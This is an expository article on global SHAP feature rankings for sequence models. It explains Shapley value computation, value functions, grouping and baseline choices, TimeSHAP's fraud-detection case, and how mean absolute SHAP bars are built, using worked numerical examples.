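# Global SHAP summaries for sequence models: how feature rankings are built from Shapley values and what they can show

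## Shapley values, SHAP and sequence models

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. It divides a single prediction among the input features, giving each a positive or negative share. The shares are calculated using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a fair way for a group of players to split what they had earned together. Statisticians applied it to regression models as early as 2001, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought it and several competing methods into one framework. A global SHAP summary combines the explanations of many predictions into one score per feature.

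A global SHAP summary is usually a bar chart. SLDS LMU's *Global SHAP*, a set of lecture slides from Munich, shows a typical example for a model that predicts bicycle rentals. The chart ranks ten features, with temperature first, followed by year, season and humidity, and public holidays last. The length of each bar is the average size of that feature's SHAP values, and the slides conclude that temperature and year have by far the most influence on the predictions.

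Readers use this chart to see what the model relies on, and often to decide which features to study further and which to discard. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, describe both uses as common practice in the sciences. The conclusions the bars can support depend on how they are calculated, starting with a single prediction.

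### The number to explain

A sequence model takes an ordered list as input, such as the words of a review, the events in a customer's account history, or a patient's hourly heart rate. Its output may be complicated, but SHAP can only divide a single number among the inputs.

For a classifier, the simplest output to explain is the probability of one class. *Emotion classification multiclass example*, a notebook in the documentation of the SHAP software library, uses BERT, a neural network for text, to sort sentences into six emotions. Each sentence therefore has six separate explanations, one for each emotion's probability. For "i didnt feel humiliated", the model gives sadness a probability of 0.996, compared with 0.132 when all the words are hidden. SHAP attributes 0.855 of the difference, which is about 0.865, to "humiliated" and almost nothing to the other words. The negation barely counts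 for this model. SHAP values describe what moved the output, not whether the output was sensible.

The alternative is the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability. Log odds spread out probabilities near 0 and 1. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99 adds the same 0.01 in probability as moving from 0.50 to 0.51, but the first adds about 0.70 in log odds and the second 0.04. The notebook recommends log odds where it makes sense to add and subtract effects, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) likewise explains a class's raw score before its conversion to a probability. The choice of scale can change the explanation. In the sentence above, "feel" counts slightly against sadness in probability (−0.004) but slightly in favour of it in log odds (+0.201), where it becomes the second-largest contribution.

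A generative language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) rather than to a fixed list of classes. To use it as a classifier, one can put the question in the prompt and take the log-probability of a label word, such as "positive", as the number that Shapley values divide among the inputs. SHAP's notebook *Text to Text Explanation* similarly explains the log odds of the tokens in a summarising model's output. When the model returns only text, the notebook approximates the log odds with a second model that measures text similarity, so the explanation depends partly on that second model.

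### The Shapley formula

In the game-theoretic picture the features are the players and the prediction is what they earn. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in a subset $S$ are known. The function $v$ is the value function. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

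The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to a set $S$ of features that are already known. The fraction in front weights this change by the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when features are revealed one at a time in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in output from adding feature $i$, taken over all possible orders.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) contains an example small enough to work by hand. A model gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both fever and cough, and 0 to everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average score is 20. This is $v(\varnothing)$, the output when neither symptom is known. For a patient with both symptoms, if only the fever is known, the patient either has a cough (score 80) or does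 not (score 0), each with probability one half, so $v(\{\text{fever}\}) = 40$. By the same reasoning, $v(\{\text{cough}\}) = 40$, and with both known the output is 80.

| Order of joining | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Cough, then fever | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 30 | 30 |

The two values add up to 60, which is the prediction of 80 minus the starting point of 20. This holds in general:

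$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i, \qquad \phi_0 = v(\varnothing).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the input $x$, and $\phi_0$ is the base value, the output when no feature is known. The SHAP values always sum to the prediction minus the base value. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, game theorists call it efficiency, and it is what "additive" refers to in the method's name. (Game theory also has an axiom called additivity, which is a different matter: the Shapley values of a sum of two games are the sums of the Shapley values of each.)

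Many other rules would also produce shares with the right total. One could reveal the features in a single fixed order and credit each with whatever it added, but this can rank them wrongly. A second model from the 2018 paper adds 10 points to the first model's score for anyone with a cough. The average score is now 25, and the patient with both symptoms scores 90. Cough matters more than fever in this model, and its SHAP value is higher, at 35 compared with 30 for fever. A fixed order with cough first gives cough only 25 and fever 40. The paper shows that the Saabas method, an existing heuristic for decision trees, makes the same mistake. Shapley values have the property that is important for ranking features, called consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before whatever else is known, its share does not fall. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a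 given value function, the Shapley value is the only additive rule with local accuracy, consistency and a third, nearly trivial property (a feature that is absent gets zero).

It is less clear that people find these shares natural. When Lundberg and colleagues showed the first fever-and-cough model to 34 online participants and asked them to divide the 60 points, the most common answer was an equal split. This offers some support, but dividing credit between two symmetrical features is much simpler than dividing it among the words of a forty-word sentence.

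### Three meanings of "not known"

The formula does not specify how to compute $v(S)$, and most models cannot run with part of their input missing. There are three standard ways to fill in the hidden features. Here $x_S$ is the known part of the input, $\bar S$ is the set of hidden features, and $z$ is a random input drawn from a background dataset $D$.

Interventional SHAP fills the gaps from random background inputs, without regard to the part that is known, and averages the outputs:

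$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S, z_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Conditional SHAP averages only over inputs that agree with $x$ on the known features, so that the replacements are plausible given the rest:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\bigl[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Baseline SHAP uses one fixed reference input $r$ and takes no average:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}).$$

Suppose the hidden feature is a patient's heart rate at five o'clock. Interventional SHAP replaces it with five o'clock readings from other patients, regardless of this patient's heart rate at four and six. Conditional SHAP uses values that are likely given those two readings. Baseline SHAP might always use the average heart rate.

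Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, then simplified the computation by assuming that features are independent. The conditional and interventional versions are the same under that assumption but generally differ without it, and neighbouring words or hours are seldom independent. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that the popular algorithms typically compute the interventional version. A paper that reports "SHAP values" without further detail therefore leaves out part of the definition. Sarpong and Commey argue that every feature-attribution method makes such assumptions, so they want authors to report the value function along with the result.

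SHAP's standard tool for text, the text masker, computes baseline SHAP. According to SHAP's documentation, it replaces hidden tokens with the model's own mask token, or with "…" if the model has none, and returns a single masked version with no averaging. *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022), a review for language processing, describes the base value as the model's average prediction, which is right for interventional SHAP and gives one number for a whole dataset. In the emotion notebook, the base value is instead the output for a fully masked sentence. For sadness, it is 0.132, 0.144 and 0.153 in three different sentences, presumably because longer sentences contain more masks. Contributions from different sentences therefore start from slightly different values.

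### Why the computation needs shortcuts

Each feature is either known or hidden, so $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets. The exact formula uses the model's output for every subset. Ten columns of bicycle data give 1,024 subsets, a twenty-word sentence gives 1,048,576, and a hundred-word paragraph gives about $10^{30}$. With interventional SHAP, the model must run many times for each subset, once per background input.

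SHAP values can be computed exactly and quickly for some models. Tree SHAP does this for decision trees, and Marzouk and colleagues proved that interventional and baseline SHAP are also tractable for weighted automata, simple sequence models that multiply together one matrix per symbol. For neural networks, they proved that exact computation is NP-hard or similarly hard in a range of settings. For recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, even baseline SHAP is this hard. If the conjecture that P ≠ NP is true, no algorithm can be both exact and fast on all such networks. People who explain text models almost always use approximations.

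KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model. It draws a sample of subsets, runs the model on each with the other features hidden, and records the outputs. It then fits a linear regression to those outputs, with one yes-or-no variable per feature for "known" or "hidden". The fitted coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. The regression recovers Shapley values because of the weight it gives to each subset of size $s$:

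$$\pi(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}.$$

With six words, a subset that reveals one word has weight 1/6, a subset of two has 1/24 and a subset of three has 1/36. The weights then rise again, to 1/24 for four words and 1/6 for five. Nearly empty and nearly full subsets get the most weight because they come closest to showing the effect of one feature alone or the effect of removing it. The empty and full subsets have infinite weight, so in practice the regression must match the base value and the prediction exactly.

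KernelSHAP would give exact Shapley values for the chosen value function if it used all $2^n$ subsets. When it samples subsets, it only estimates them, and the individual shares can be wrong even though their total is right. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, repeating each estimate 200 times, and found that it needed fewer model runs than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy. Results from two small trees are weak evidence of how well it works on long documents. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that no one has proved a bound on how far KernelSHAP's estimates lie from the true values.

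The library's Partition explainer reduces computation differently. It arranges the features in a hierarchy, which for text is a tree of nested spans, and uses only the orders of joining that keep each span together. If "the film was dull" is split into "the film" and "was dull", 8 of the 24 possible word orders keep both pairs intact. The explainer therefore never evaluates the model with only "film" and "dull" visible. It still needs 12 of the 16 subsets for this short sentence, but the saving grows quickly with length. According to SHAP's documentation, the exact running time is quadratic in the number of features for a balanced tree, so a hundred tokens need on the order of ten thousand evaluations.

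The Partition explainer produces Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. When groups are nested inside groups, some call them Winter values, as SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* explains. They equal ordinary Shapley values when the model is linear. Otherwise they depend on the tree of groups, and the same text can be divided into different trees. SHAP's text masker builds its own tree, while *SCAR* (2025), a method that divides a reward model's score among parts of a generated answer, can take its spans from a grammatical parse, which keeps noun phrases and verb phrases whole. A global ranking built with the Partition explainer therefore depends on the grouping its author chose, and readers should expect the author to state it.

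### From one prediction to a whole dataset

The explanations so far have been local, meaning that each accounts for one output on one input. The value of 0.855 for "humiliated" applies only to the sentence in which it was computed. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a dataset. Lundberg and Lee designed SHAP for local explanation, and their 2017 paper deals with methods that explain a prediction "based on a single input".

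The global use followed a year later, largely because Tree SHAP was fast. It could explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds, which made it practical to explain every row of a dataset. The 2018 paper did this for 9,932 people in an American health survey, plotting each person's SHAP values and sorting the features by the sum of their absolute values. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019; journal version 2020), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues developed this into a general approach of building global explanations from local ones, and printed the now familiar bar chart of average magnitudes beside a plot of the individual values. They estimated that a general-purpose method would have taken almost two days of processor time to produce the basic explanations for one of their datasets, on kidney disease.

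SHAP bar charts are harder to build for sequence models than for tree models on tabular data. The chart summarizes a table of SHAP values with a row for each prediction and a column for each feature, and each bar is the average absolute value in one column. Large neural networks have no equivalent of Tree SHAP, so each row is an estimate. The columns are also a problem because they don't have a fixed meaning in text. In the bicycle data, the temperature column means the same thing in every row, but the fourth word is "humiliated" in one sentence and something unrelated in the next, and a third sentence may have only three words. Marzouk and colleagues fix the length of the input and define a global value for each position at that length. These values are mathematically well defined, but they measure the importance of positions, which few readers of a bar chart want to know.

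## What counts as a feature in a sequence

Unlike a table, a sequence has no columns to use as the features in a bar chart. Before computing SHAP values and averaging them over a dataset, an analyst has to decide which units receive a value and which units in different sequences count as the same feature. These decisions about the players in the Shapley game can change the ranking.

### Positions, words, events, channels and cells

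Suppose a hospital model reads 24 hourly measurements of heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure, arranged in a grid with 3 rows and 24 columns. An analyst can treat each row (a channel), each column (an event, or time step) or each of the 72 cells as a player. Text has only one row, so the usual choice is between a token's position and its type, meaning the word or word piece wherever it occurs.

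| Player | What one bar stands for | Question the ranking addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The step with a given number, whatever it contains | Where in the input does the evidence lie? |
| Token type | One word or word piece, wherever it occurs | Which words move the output? |
| Event | One step with all its variables | How far back does the evidence go? |
| Channel | One variable over the whole sequence | Which sensor or data field matters? |
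| Cell | One variable at one step | Which variable matters when? |

Channels are the closest equivalent to spreadsheet columns, because a channel such as heart rate measures the same thing in every patient, however long the stay. But a channel ranking cannot show that heart rate mattered only in the last two hours. Cells can show this, though with far more subsets to consider. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, explain forecasts made from 24 hourly readings of 14 weather variables. There are $2^{14}$ = 16,384 subsets if the players are channels, about 17 million if they are time steps, and $2^{336}$, or roughly $10^{101}$, if they are cells.

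Even in text, a feature may be only part of a word. In SHAP's emotion notebook, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits "didnt" into "didn" and "t", which receive separate values of 0.009 and 0.001 for sadness. A ranking by token type would therefore have a bar for "t" that combines fragments of "didnt", "cant" and "wont". An analyst who wants bars for whole words has to join the pieces. Some token types also occur far more often than others, which affects how their values should be pooled.

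### Lining up sequences of different lengths

Two sentences from the same notebook show why positions make poor columns for text. In the one that begins "i can go from feeling so hopeless", the seventh word, "hopeless", has a SHAP value of 0.599 for sadness. In "im grabbing a minute to post i feel greedy wrong", the seventh word, "i", has a value of 0.000. The average for position 7 is about 0.30, which matches neither word's value and would change with a different sample of sentences.

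The notebook's remaining example, "i didnt feel humiliated", has no seventh word. The analyst can leave it out of the average or pad it with blanks. If a blank is the same whether it counts as known or hidden, its SHAP value is zero, so padding lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.20. In a large dataset, padding makes late positions look unimportant because few texts reach them.

The fixed length that Marzouk and colleagues use avoids these gaps. For a chosen length $n$, their global value for position $i$ is

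$$\Phi_i(n) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D^{(n)}}\bigl[\phi_i(x)\bigr],$$

the average SHAP value at that position over random inputs. It keeps the signs, so a position that raises the output as often as it lowers it can score close to zero.

The definition is useful mainly for studying what can be computed. Marzouk and colleagues proved that, for weighted automata, this global average can be computed in polynomial time under interventional and baseline SHAP, as the local values can. Their proof covers inputs generated by a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. The time is polynomial in the sizes of the automaton and the Markov model, the sequence length and the number of symbols. This is a strong result because the number of possible sequences in the average grows exponentially with their length.

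For recurrent networks, by contrast, SHAP values are hard to compute. Suppose a network outputs 1 or 0 for each string of length $n$, and the background is random strings of that length. The SHAP values of any one string must add up to the network's output on it minus the share of all strings for which the output is 1. If the output on the chosen string is 0 and the values add up to zero, then the network outputs 0 for every string of that length. A fast method for computing SHAP values would therefore also be a fast way to find out whether the network ever outputs 1. Marzouk and colleagues showed that this question is NP-hard for recurrent networks with ReLU units (a common type that sets negative values to zero), by encoding in it the known hard problem of finding a string that differs in at most $k$ places from every string on a list. Computing global SHAP values with baseline SHAP is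 coNP-hard, a similar level of difficulty, even when the inputs come from a finite dataset.

Giving every sequence the same length ensures that each position has a value, but the same position can still hold different kinds of content in different sequences. Ranking positions makes sense only when each position already means the same thing in every sequence, as with the seventh hour after admission or the seventh digit of a product code. In other data, the analyst has to define features that correspond across sequences.

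One way to align positions across sequences is to count from an event that every sequence has. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) number a bank client's events backwards from the transaction that set off a fraud alert, so index 0 is always the suspect transaction and −1 is the event before it. Another way is to stretch or squeeze each series to a common length. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, by Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), the astronomical light curves all have 4,767 points because the dataset's makers interpolated them. Forecasting models often need neither step, since they read a window of constant length, such as the last 24 hours, but a column labelled "six hours ago" still mixes morning and evening values when the windows end at different times of day.

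### Grouping changes the shares

The SHAP values of smaller units generally don't add up to the value the larger unit would have received as a single player. This applies when summing cells into channels, word pieces into words, or words into phrases.

A simple example is the model $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. The output is 0 until all three features are known, so the last feature to join adds the whole 1. Each feature is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. If $\{x_1, x_2\}$ joins as one player, there are two players and each is last in half the orders, so the pair gets 1/2. The separate values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to 2/3.

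The choice of players can reverse a ranking. Let $f = x_1 x_2 x_3 + 0.2\,x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are heart-rate readings and $x_3$ is an oxygen reading with a small separate effect. With cells as players, the heart-rate values add up to 0.67 and oxygen gets 0.53. With channels as players, heart rate gets 0.50 and oxygen gets 0.70. Both calculations are correct. A channel would also rise in the summed ranking simply because its monitor recorded more often. If the model multiplied $k$ heart-rate readings by one oxygen reading, heart rate would get $k/(k+1)$ of the product when its cells are summed, but always 1/2 as a channel.

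A general formula shows when this happens. Zhao and colleagues, in a proof about sampling error, write the value function as a sum of joint effects,

$$v(S) = \sum_{A \subseteq S} a_A,$$

where $a_A$ is the part of the output that appears only when every feature in the set $A$ is known. The Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the members of $A$, so feature $i$ receives $\sum_{A \ni i} a_A/|A|$. When features form groups, the division is instead among the groups that $A$ touches, and group $G$ receives

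$$\phi_G = \sum_{A \cap G \neq \varnothing} \frac{a_A}{b(A)},$$

where $b(A)$ is the number of groups with at least one member in $A$. For effects of single features and of pairs, this equals the sum of the members' separate values. A difference can arise only when three or more features act jointly. Grouping is therefore harmless in a linear model, but nobody can assume so for a neural network that reads a paragraph or a day of sensor data.

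Much applied work adds up the small values anyway. In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) compared eleven earlier explanation systems for detecting faults and attacks in industrial plants. Six combined each sensor's scores after computing them, four used no groups, and one formed groups beforehand. *ShaTS* forms groups first and then computes Shapley values for them. The groups can be time steps, single sensors, or sets of sensors that belong to the same process. Franco de la Peña and colleagues report that, on data from a water-treatment plant, its explanations were more precise than SHAP's and took less computation.

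They present grouping beforehand as the better way to preserve dependencies over time. The arithmetic supports a narrower claim, that the two procedures measure different things. The sum is the total credit a sensor's readings receive when each can be known or unknown on its own. The group value treats the sensor as either present or absent, which fits better when the purpose is to decide which sensors to keep. The Owen values that SHAP's Partition explainer computes are a compromise. In the three-factor example, they give the pair 1/2 and then divide it into two quarters, so the individual values add up to the group value.

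Plots can also group tokens without notice. For the sentence that begins "i can go", the emotion notebook's probability plot gives separate values for "someone" (−0.004) and "who" (0.001), but its log-odds plot gives a single value, −0.11, for "someone who". Anyone who collects values from such plots by label will treat "someone" and "someone who" as different features.

### What stands in for a missing step

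Computing Shapley values also requires a way to make each player absent. In a table, one can only change the value in a column, but in a sequence one can also remove the position itself.

Suppose a model reads "the food was not good" and the analyst hides "not". If a mask token replaces the word, the model receives "the food was [MASK] good". If the word is deleted, the model receives "the food was good", which has the opposite meaning, and every later word moves up by one place. The contribution of "not" is measured against a different sentence in each case, so the two values may not be close. A model may never have seen a text with many masks when it was trained for the task, while deletion can produce ordinary sentences that mean something else.

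The choice also affects the base value. When each hidden token is replaced by its own mask, a fully hidden sentence keeps its length, which is why the three sentences in the emotion notebook have different base values for sadness (0.132, 0.144 and 0.153). These values don't simply rise with length, since the ten-word sentence has a higher one than the 21-word sentence. The gap is wider for joy, where the base value is 0.282 for the ten-word sentence and 0.200 for the 21-word one. The model gives both a final probability of joy close to 0.001, so the words' SHAP values sum to −0.281 in the shorter sentence and −0.199 in the longer one. The totals differ by about 40 percent even though the predictions are nearly identical.

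A global summary that pools these values adds up numbers measured from different base values. The differences between the base values are small next to the 0.599 for "hopeless", but they are larger than most of the other values in these sentences, so they could affect the middle and bottom of a ranking. SHAP's text masker has a setting that collapses a run of masks into one, which makes every fully hidden text identical and so gives it the same base value. Deleting the hidden words would also give a single base value, because every fully hidden text would be empty. But deletion shortens the sentence each time the analyst hides a word, and collapsing shortens it whenever neighbouring words are hidden together. An author who pools text explanations can at least report how much the base value varies.

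In numerical series, a removed value is usually replaced by an average. If a feature is constant, this replacement changes nothing, so the feature scores zero however the model uses it. Bento and colleagues noticed this in their bank data, where two constant features had a contribution of exactly zero in every sequence. An average is also an odd replacement for a category, since nothing lies halfway between a login and a money transfer.

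Papadeas and colleagues compared two stand-ins on five time-series datasets and four classifiers: a series of zeros, and the average training series, computed separately for each time point. They often performed equally well, and the average did better in some cases. This is only partly reassuring, because both are smooth, artificial inputs. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) object to both kinds, arguing that a stretch of signal has no natural "off" state. A flat line in an electrocardiogram, for example, is not a neutral heartbeat. *GRAIL* uses a statistical model to generate a plausible replacement for each missing part of the beat and averages the output over many replacements.

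The results depend heavily on the test. Menadjiev and colleagues scored explanations by how well they matched the model's reaction when parts of the signal were missing. On synthetic data, *GRAIL* scored 0.87 when the test also used generated replacements and −0.18 when it used a neutral artificial filler. On real heartbeats, the scores were 0.83 and 0.37. Some of this gap is expected, because a method does best on a test that fills in missing parts the same way it does. Menadjiev and colleagues also found that their generator's estimates of its uncertainty were inaccurate. For medical signals, a plausible replacement seems a better starting point than a flat line, but it requires a second model, which can also be wrong.

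### TimeSHAP and the fraud alerts

*TimeSHAP* shows how these choices work together, because Bento and colleagues had to make nearly all of them. Their model was a recurrent network at Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company. The model takes a client's history of logins, transactions and enrolments (changes to account settings, such as a new password or device) and estimates the probability that a thief has taken over the account. The data contained about 20 million events.

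A recurrent network summarises past events in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it combines with each new event instead of reprocessing the whole history. The easiest way to apply KernelSHAP is to freeze this state and vary only the latest event. But every subset then includes the full history, and because the past is never removed, it receives no credit and the latest event receives all of it. Treating the hidden state as one additional player is somewhat better because the past as a whole receives a share of the credit, but that share cannot be traced to individual events.

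Bento and colleagues instead vary the original inputs and run the network again from the beginning. The history is a matrix $X$ with one row per feature and one column per event. A matrix $B$ of the same size contains each feature's training average, repeated in every column. To explain features, they replace whole rows of $X$ with rows of $B$, and to explain events they replace whole columns:

$$h^{\text{feature}}(z) = D_z X + (I - D_z)B, \qquad h^{\text{event}}(z) = X D_z + B(I - D_z).$$

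Here $z$ is a list of ones (keep) and zeros (replace), $D_z$ is the matrix with $z$ on its diagonal, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by $D_z$ on the left selects rows, and multiplying by it on the right selects columns. KernelSHAP then runs as usual on the altered histories. In both cases the input is $B$ when nothing is kept and $X$ when everything is kept, so the event values and the feature values divide the same total in different ways.

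Long histories are a problem for the event version. The median client had 138.5 events, and the 32,000 subsets that Bento and colleagues could afford to sample are a vanishing fraction of $2^{138}$. Their solution is to merge old events into one player. The algorithm cuts the history in two just before the latest event and treats the older part and the recent part as the only players. Their exact Shapley values need just four runs of the network, and the older part receives

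$$w_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\text{old}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\text{all}) - v(\text{recent})\bigr].$$

If the size of this value is below a tolerance $\eta$, the algorithm treats everything older than the cut as a single player. Otherwise, it moves the cut back by one event and repeats the test. The number of tests grows only linearly with the length of the history.

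Bento and colleagues tested the pruning on 1,000 histories that the model had flagged, repeating the computation ten times to measure its noise.

| | No pruning | $\eta$ = 0.01 | $\eta$ = 0.025 | $\eta$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of events to explain | 182.1 | 50.0 | 32.9 | 19.7 |
| Median number of events to explain | 138.5 | 23.0 | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| Histories short enough for exact values | 10.0% | 36.5% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
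| Relative standard deviation over ten runs | 1.71 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

They chose 0.025 as a balance between detail and stability. This is a large improvement, but the relative standard deviation is still 0.98, so the spread between runs was about as large as the average value. Pruning also relies on the combined value of the old events, which can be small even when two of them have large effects in opposite directions. Because the merged block is a group treated as a single player, merging can also change the values of the events that remain.

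A similar reduction in the number of players makes cell-level explanations possible. *TimeSHAP* first finds the important events and the important features, then gives separate values only to the cells where they cross. In the paper's illustration, a history of 60 events with 10 features has 600 cells. With two important events and three important features, 6 cells are separate players, and the other 594 are combined into 7 groups.

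For the global summary, Bento and colleagues explained the first alert in each flagged history and averaged the results by index. The latest event contributed 0.28 on average, or 41 percent of the score. The four events before it contributed between 0.03 and 0.13 each, and most older events contributed almost nothing. Index −1 had a lower average (0.06) than its neighbours because the event before a transaction is often a login, and logins tended to contribute little. Counting back from the alert meant that index −1 held fairly similar events across histories, whereas the seventh word has no consistent content across sentences.

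Clients differ widely around the average. In one history of 286 events, the latest transaction contributed only 0.001 to a score of 0.84, while the event four steps earlier contributed 0.48. That event was an enrolment followed by a login and a transaction, a sequence that fraud analysts recognise from many stolen accounts. The earlier events already gave the model enough evidence for its score. An explanation with a frozen hidden state would have attributed everything to the last transaction.

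Among the features, transaction type ranked first with an average contribution of 0.29, followed by event type at 0.092 and the client's age at 0.090. The age result led Bento and colleagues to run a bias audit, which found a higher rate of false alarms for older clients. The ranking alone could not have established this bias, because a feature can change scores a great deal without causing more errors for one group, and older clients may really be victims more often.

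All of these averages come from histories with a positive prediction. By local accuracy, the values in each history add up to its score minus the base value, so selecting only high scores makes the contributions mostly positive. The summary shows which features contribute to the model's alerts. It leaves out the clients the model cleared, and a feature that mainly prevents alerts could rank much higher among them. The 41 percent also applies only to flagged accounts.

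### Segments, shapes and cells in newer methods

More recent work on time series has mostly used players larger than a single cell but smaller than a whole channel. The common choice is a segment, a run of neighbouring steps that are present or absent together. Papadeas and colleagues tested eight ways of cutting a series into segments. The number of segments mattered more than the method, and equal-length segments usually did at least as well as those from algorithms that search for natural breaks. Exceptions included the light curves with ResNet, the only deep neural network among the four classifiers.

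If a ten-step segment has a value of 0.5 and each step inherits that value, the steps add up to 5. Papadeas and colleagues instead divide the value by the segment's length, so each step gets 0.05 and the total stays 0.5. In most of their tests, this also improved the scores of the explanations. The division matters considerably for a global ranking because, without it, a ten-step segment adds twice as much to any sum over steps as a five-step segment with the same total effect.

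Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, divide the input by both variable and time. They group statistically dependent variables, then split each group's timeline wherever its distribution shifts. A player is one group of variables during one segment. On four datasets, covering human movement, power equipment, heart signals and share prices, removing the parts their method ranked highest damaged predictions more than removing those ranked highest by five other SHAP methods. On the power data, using equal-length segments instead lowered the score from 25.9 to 23.3, while leaving the variables ungrouped lowered it to 18.2. This fits the finding of Papadeas and colleagues that the exact position of the cuts is secondary, although ungrouping the variables also increased the number of players from about 24 to 41.

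Tests with planted patterns tend to favour the method whose players match the pattern. Kim and Park planted patterns made of variable groups and segments in artificial data, and their method recovered them best, with an average overlap of 0.40 compared with 0.08 for KernelSHAP. They acknowledge that this design may favour their method. Zhao and colleagues instead made one variable matter only around step 9 of the window and another only around step 17. Their cell-level method placed the two at 9.4 and 16.4. Kim and Park's method placed them at 13.0 and 11.5, in the wrong order, and methods with whole channels or whole time windows as players could not separate the two moments.

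Zhao and colleagues point out that cell values cannot be added up over time afterwards to give the values of a game between channels, for the reasons that apply to any grouping. Their real data also contained less for the finer method to detect. Most of the profiles over time were nearly flat, and the average position of the evidence lay between 11.4 and 14.3 in a window whose midpoint is 11.5. Their values also differ in meaning from ordinary SHAP values. The payoff is the negative squared error of the forecast, so a positive value means that a cell made the forecast more accurate, not that it raised the forecast.

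When players are defined separately for each series, a column of Shapley values may not refer to the same feature in every row. Kim and Park form their variable groups once, from the training data, but find new segments for every input. In their stock-market example, "segment 4" of the moving-average group covers the last seven trading days of one window and the last ten of another. Each explanation is clear by itself, but there is no obvious way to average the two.

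One answer is to identify segments by what they contain. *ShapeX* (2025) learns a set of shapelets, which are short characteristic shapes, and marks the stretch of each series that matches each shapelet. Every player then belongs to a particular shapelet, so an analyst can collect that shapelet's values across series, wherever it occurs. *GRAIL* uses the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave, which are successive parts of a heartbeat already named in cardiology. The QRS complex is the same feature in every beat, even if it begins at a different sample number. Facts without a place in time, such as the patient's age and sex, can also be players.

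This depends on someone knowing the regions beforehand. When Menadjiev and colleagues let an algorithm find the regions, the score on heartbeats in the test that used generated replacements fell from 0.83 to 0.50. Industrial sensors and most other signals have no agreed list of parts, so an analyst who wants a global ranking by segment has to supply one.

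## How mean absolute SHAP values produce a ranking

The length of a bar in a global SHAP summary, the average size of one feature's SHAP values, can be written as a formula. For feature $j$ and $m$ explained inputs, it is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\phi_{ij}|,$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ in input $i$ and the vertical lines remove its sign. According to SHAP's documentation, the library's bar plot computes this score when it receives a table of values, and it shows at most ten bars unless the user asks for more.

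### A small table worked by hand

Suppose a hospital model estimates the probability that a patient will deteriorate within a day. Its base value is 0.30, and each of its three channels is one player.

| Patient | Heart rate | Oxygen | Blood pressure | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.02 | 0.58 |
| B | −0.20 | +0.12 | +0.03 | 0.25 |
| C | +0.15 | +0.08 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| D | −0.17 | +0.10 | +0.02 | 0.25 |
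| Mean absolute value | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 | |

Heart rate ranks first with a score of 0.18, which means it moved the predicted risk by 18 percentage points on average, up for some patients and down for others. If the signs were kept, its average would be −0.005 and it would rank last.

The score is in the units of the model's output. Heart rate accounts for 60 percent of the combined length of the bars, but this does not mean that it accounts for 60 percent of the predictions. The bars add up to 0.30, while the four predictions lie only 0.15 from the base value on average. The two figures differ because local accuracy applies to the signed SHAP values in each row, where opposite contributions cancel, and taking absolute values removes the cancelling.

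The score is calculated without using any record of which patients deteriorated, so it isn't a share of the model's accuracy. Scrambling those records after training would sharply reduce the model's measured accuracy but leave every bar the same length. Heart rate's score of 0.18 is in units of probability here, but it isn't the probability that heart rate matters. Scores calculated in log odds can be well above 1.

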